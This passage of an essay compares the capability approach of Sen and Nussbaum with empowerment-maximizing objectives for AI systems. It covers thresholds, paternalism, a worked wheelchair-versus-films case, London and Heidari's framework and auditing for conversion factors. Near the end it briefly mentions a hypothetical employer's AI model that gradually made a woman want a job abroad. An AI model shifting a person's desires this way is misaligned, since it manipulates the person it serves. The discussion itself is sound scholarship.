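| Who decides? | Whoever describes the outcomes or lists the goals | The people concerned, by public discussion | Nussbaum proposes the list, and each society works out the details |
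| Can a gain in one area make up for a loss in another? | Yes, bit for bit | Sometimes, depending on the weights people accept | Not below a threshold |
| Is there a point at which people have enough? | No | Only a minimum for basic needs | Yes, in each of the ten areas |
| What do children need? | Options later in life | Freedom now and later | Some functionings themselves, such as schooling |

The capability approach and empowerment maximization differ in substance over which options count. Ratti and Graves give the example of the capability to become a hitman, which conflicts with human flourishing. A measure that treats all goals alike counts this as one more goal a person could attain. It also counts trivial options. Having a tenth brand of washing powder to choose from matters less than being able to vote, and Sen objected to counting options partly because a count treats them as equal.

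Whether to aim for a maximum or for enough is especially important for a capable AI system. Any measure will leave something out, and a system that pushes the measure as high as possible may sacrifice whatever is missing. Heitzig and Potham expect their own measure to miss some aspects of power, so their system would favour higher-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. Thresholds also limit the danger, because the system has no reason to keep pushing once everyone is above them. But Ratti and Graves observe that it isn't clear where Nussbaum's thresholds lie. Her theory also has no rule for dividing what is left once everyone has reached them, so a designer would need another rule for most decisions in a rich country.

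For adults, Nussbaum thinks governments should secure capabilities and leave people to decide whether to use them. She allows governments to require more of children, such as attending school, because someone who never learned to read won't have that capability later. In an interview with the education researcher Madoka Saito, published in 2003, Sen similarly said that a child may refuse a measles jab but will have more freedom as an adult if she has it.

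A system that maximized empowerment over a lifetime would agree about the jab. But it might also make a six-year-old practise languages and mathematics from breakfast until bedtime, if that opened the most careers. Nussbaum's list includes play and affection for their own sake, so she could object to this schedule without showing that the child will have fewer options at thirty.

The contrast is greater for someone who will never have many options. A woman with advanced dementia may have close to 0 bits of empowerment whatever her carers do. A system that maximized her empowerment would then have almost no reason to keep her clean, comfortable and in company. Nussbaum argues that people with severe cognitive disabilities have the same entitlements as everybody else, and that a guardian should exercise any they can't exercise themselves.

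### A film service or a wheelchair

Suppose a woman can walk only a few steps and hasn't left her flat for six years. An AI system that administers a small grant can buy her either a service with 255 films or a powered wheelchair that would take her to 15 places in town. With the film service, she could watch one film each afternoon or none, which gives her 256 possible outcomes. With the wheelchair, she could visit one place each afternoon or stay at home, which gives her 16.

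| How the system judges | Film service | Wheelchair | Better purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, with each film and each place as one outcome | 8 bits | 4 bits | Films |
| Empowerment, with 20 activities recorded at each place | 8 bits | 8.23 bits | Wheelchair |
| Goal-based power, if she often chooses badly (β = 4) | 2.99 bits | 3.30 bits | Wheelchair |
| Goal-based power, if she chooses better (β = 5) | 5.11 bits | 3.72 bits | Films |
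| Nussbaum's thresholds | Still unable to go out | Able to go out | Wheelchair |
| Satisfied desires, if she now prefers films | More satisfied | Less satisfied | Films |

The wheelchair scores higher on empowerment only if somebody has recorded enough detail about the town. It scores higher on goal-based power only if she is bad at picking from a long list of films, which is unrelated to whether she can leave the flat. Nussbaum's account favors the wheelchair because bodily integrity includes moving freely from place to place, which this woman cannot do. She also sees few people, and she doesn't need the grant to have some form of play. Sen would probably choose the wheelchair too, but only after asking what she and others have reason to value.

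Her desires are harder to interpret. After six years indoors, she may have adapted by no longer wanting what she couldn't have, or she may simply love films. She would give the same answer in both cases if asked what she wants. A desire theorist who counts only informed desires might want to know what she would say after a month with the wheelchair.

Defenders of the capability approach usually answer the charge of paternalism by pointing out that nobody has to use a capability. A woman who is given a wheelchair, for example, can leave it in the hall. This reply is weaker when the budget is fixed, because money spent on the wheelchair can't be spent on the films she would have preferred.

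The system could instead ask her which purchase she would like. She would then have 271 possible outcomes, or 8.08 bits, which is more than either purchase alone would give her. Even a system that maximized empowerment would therefore have a reason to ask. Asking fits less easily with Nussbaum's theory, because the woman has the capability to go out when she chooses but loses it again if she spends the grant on films.

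### What Heitzig and Potham take from Sen

Heitzig and Potham write that the capability approach inspired their measure of power, and the measure does keep a central part of that approach. It concerns what a person could really attain, given her own limitations, other people's behaviour and the norms of her society, rather than what she owns or what the law permits.

The empowerment measure is a version of Sen's idea of real freedom, but it leaves out his account of why that freedom matters. Its neutrality axiom rules out the condition that a capability must be a freedom to do something people have reason to value. The measure also reduces each person's position to one number, whereas Foster describes the capability approach as inherently multidimensional, treating things like nutrition, knowledge and friendship separately.

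Their reasons are practical. They worry about how much an AI system would have to understand. They also write in a footnote that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile, citing the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, who has written on how to choose such a list.

Both reasons have some force, but less than they seem to. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive their own list of possible goals from what large language models have learned about human goals in general. A model that has learned that people may want to leave a violent husband has probably also learned that this matters more than a second brand of tea. Deciding who may authorize the system to act on that knowledge is harder. Giving the two goals equal weight is also a judgement about their importance, and hardly anyone would defend it.

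Measures of empowerment also need a list of goals, which may be far longer than Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities. The length is an advantage in one respect, because a mistaken entry among thousands of goals changes a person's score very little. Each of Nussbaum's capabilities can take priority over everything outside her list, so wrongly including or omitting one has larger consequences.

### London and Heidari's account of beneficial AI

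The footnote refers to an attempt to state the capability approach precisely enough for AI designers. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, begin with the formula

b = f(x; s, c)

Here b is the set of functionings a person ends up with. It depends on her resources x, the conditions s of her society, her personal characteristics c and her way f of using what she has. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all combinations of functionings she could reach. Her "real freedom", Q*, includes only the combinations that keep her at or above a minimum in every basic capability. The basic capabilities are modelled on Nussbaum's list of ten.

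London and Heidari give each possible life a separate score for each of a person's considered goals, such as career or family. They don't add these scores together, because they don't want to assume that success at work can be exchanged for family life at some fixed rate. One life is better than another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. The lives that no available alternative beats in this way are the ones the person has reason to pursue.

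They then give two conditions that any permissible interaction with an AI system must meet. It must not take away all the real freedom a person had. And for every life she had reason to pursue, it must leave open to her one at least as good by her own standards. A system that only adds options provides a "weak" benefit. Their example is a speaker that plays music on a spoken command, a minor convenience for many people. A benefit is meaningful if it improves a person's basic capabilities or the best lives open to her.

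The formulas don't always match these descriptions. As written, the formula defines improving someone's real freedom as providing something better than a combination already in Q*. A person below even one threshold has nothing in Q*, so the formula can't count lifting her above that threshold as an improvement, although London and Heidari call such benefits the most significant. Designers could fix this by adding a separate clause for people below a threshold.

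The formula can also miss the value of variety. Suppose that Jill, the graduate who wants to be an engineer, would score 5 for career and 3 for family in that profession, and that a new opening in teaching would score 3 and 5. Neither life is better on both scores, so by the formula the opening doesn't improve her life plans. Yet if she had both openings and an AI system closed one of them, it would violate the second condition. Under this approach, closing an opening wrongs her, but creating it gives her no meaningful benefit unless it also raises a basic capability. A measure of options does better here because it counts the new opening as a gain and its closure as a loss.

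The model is strongest on interference. London and Heidari imagine a man so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto the wrong underground train, and his friend pulls him off. They consider this justified because the friend knows where the man wants to go, the man is unaware of his mistake, there is no time to explain, and being pulled by the hand is a smaller burden than a journey in the wrong direction. All four conditions must hold. A daughter who installs a monitoring system in her mother's home is therefore not justified if she puts safety first and her mother prefers privacy. The model also distinguishes benefiting someone from exploiting or dominating her according to whose goals the interaction serves, which cannot be determined by counting her options.

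London and Heidari's approach doesn't solve the case of the woman whose new employer's assistant gradually made her want a job abroad, because they treat a person's considered goals as fixed and leave changes in them to later work. They also assume that the person is a competent adult. For people who have lost the ability to decide, they endorse the legal standard of substituted judgement, under which someone else tries to choose as the person would have chosen. That may work for a woman with dementia whose family knew her well, but it can't help anyone who has never had settled values.

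London and Heidari want their framework to give ethicists and engineers a common vocabulary. They don't currently intend it for automatic checks on AI systems, so people are left to judge whether a particular product meets the conditions. The framework therefore differs from an objective that a system maximizes.

### Auditing an AI tool for conversion factors

Ratti and Graves propose another use of the capability approach that leaves the judgements to people. They want companies to audit AI tools by asking which conversion factors a person must have to benefit from them, and how the developers have handled information about those factors.

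In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used American algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than White patients who were equally sick. The algorithm estimated patients' health risks from spending on their care, which is a reasonable sign of illness only in people who have access to care.

Ratti and Graves work through an imaginary case in more detail. A company uses medical records to choose patients with diabetes for deliveries of nutritious meals. If the meals need a freezer and a microwave, homeless patients can't use them. If the developers leave out scanned records because they contain gaps, they may exclude people from poorer areas. A missing blood test could mean that a patient ignored medical advice, had no transport to the clinic or was monitoring herself at home, and the developers have to decide which to assume.

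In the proposed audit, the developers write down how they built the tool, and software marks the passages that involve conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists study those passages and discuss possible changes with the developers. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti (2025) distinguishes examining how people build a system from judging its purposes from outside. The United Nations did the latter in 2019, when it assessed AI against its development goals and human rights.

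Ratti and Graves don't report carrying out such an audit, and for simplicity their example considers only health. It therefore doesn't show what an auditor should do when a tool improves people's health but weakens another capability on Nussbaum's list. Designers of an empowerment objective could still use the same questions. If a system's model of the world includes a freezer for every patient, the system will overestimate homeless patients' power, and its scores won't reveal the mistake.

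### Lists, weights and measurement

Critics of Nussbaum's list object that a philosopher should not tell everyone what a good life contains. She replies that the list is short and abstract, that each society can specify it differently, and that people remain free not to use their capabilities. For example, a nun may give up property and most recreation, so long as she could have kept them.

This makes the capability approach less paternalistic in some cases than maximizing empowerment, which would treat the nun's vows as a loss. London and Heidari distinguish a woman who works very long hours because she loves her job from one who has no real freedom to stop. An AI system that followed their approach would help the second woman and leave the first alone.

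Sen answers the objection by letting the people concerned decide through public reasoning and democratic procedures. But *The helicopter view* (2014), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, asks who the "people" are in "what people have reason to value", and whether they decide individually or together. If they decide together, a majority could leave out something that matters greatly to a few. *Positive Alignment* recommends that individual users and communities choose what their AI systems should promote. That works reasonably well for a personal assistant, but a system that allocates a town's budget needs one answer for the whole town.

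Even if people agree on a list of capabilities, they may disagree about the weights. Sen argues that they often don't need to settle this disagreement. Suppose four people think that a unit of literacy is worth a half, a third, a quarter or a fifth of a unit of health. All four will prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health. But if the choice is between three units of literacy and one of health, the person who said a half will prefer literacy (1.5 to 1) and the person who said a fifth will prefer health (1 to 0.6). An AI system that had to act would need a tie-breaking rule or a person to ask.

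Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, asks how a town should choose between a swimming pool and a bus line to a nearby city. He defines a person's gain from the bus as the increase in the value of the best situation she can reach, which explains why someone with a car gains little. But this measure, like the economists' usual rule, counts only the best option. Parikh leaves open how to compare a swimmer's gain with a commuter's, though he would generally favour helping those who have least.

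Capabilities are difficult to measure because they include things people could do but never do. A nutrition survey gives the same result for fasting and starvation, so researchers also have to find out whether food was available. The Human Development Index, to which Sen contributed, uses health, education and income, which are mostly achievements and resources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that assessing capability takes more information than the alternatives. Researchers can narrow the task to basic capabilities such as nutrition and shelter, where people more easily agree on what counts as severe deprivation, but this doesn't show how well life is going for anyone above the minimum.

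An AI assistant could learn far more than a survey does about what a particular woman is able to do. It might know whether she can manage the stairs, whether she understands her bank statements and whether her husband objects when she goes out. But it would have to watch her closely to learn this, and she might value her privacy more than any help it could then give her.
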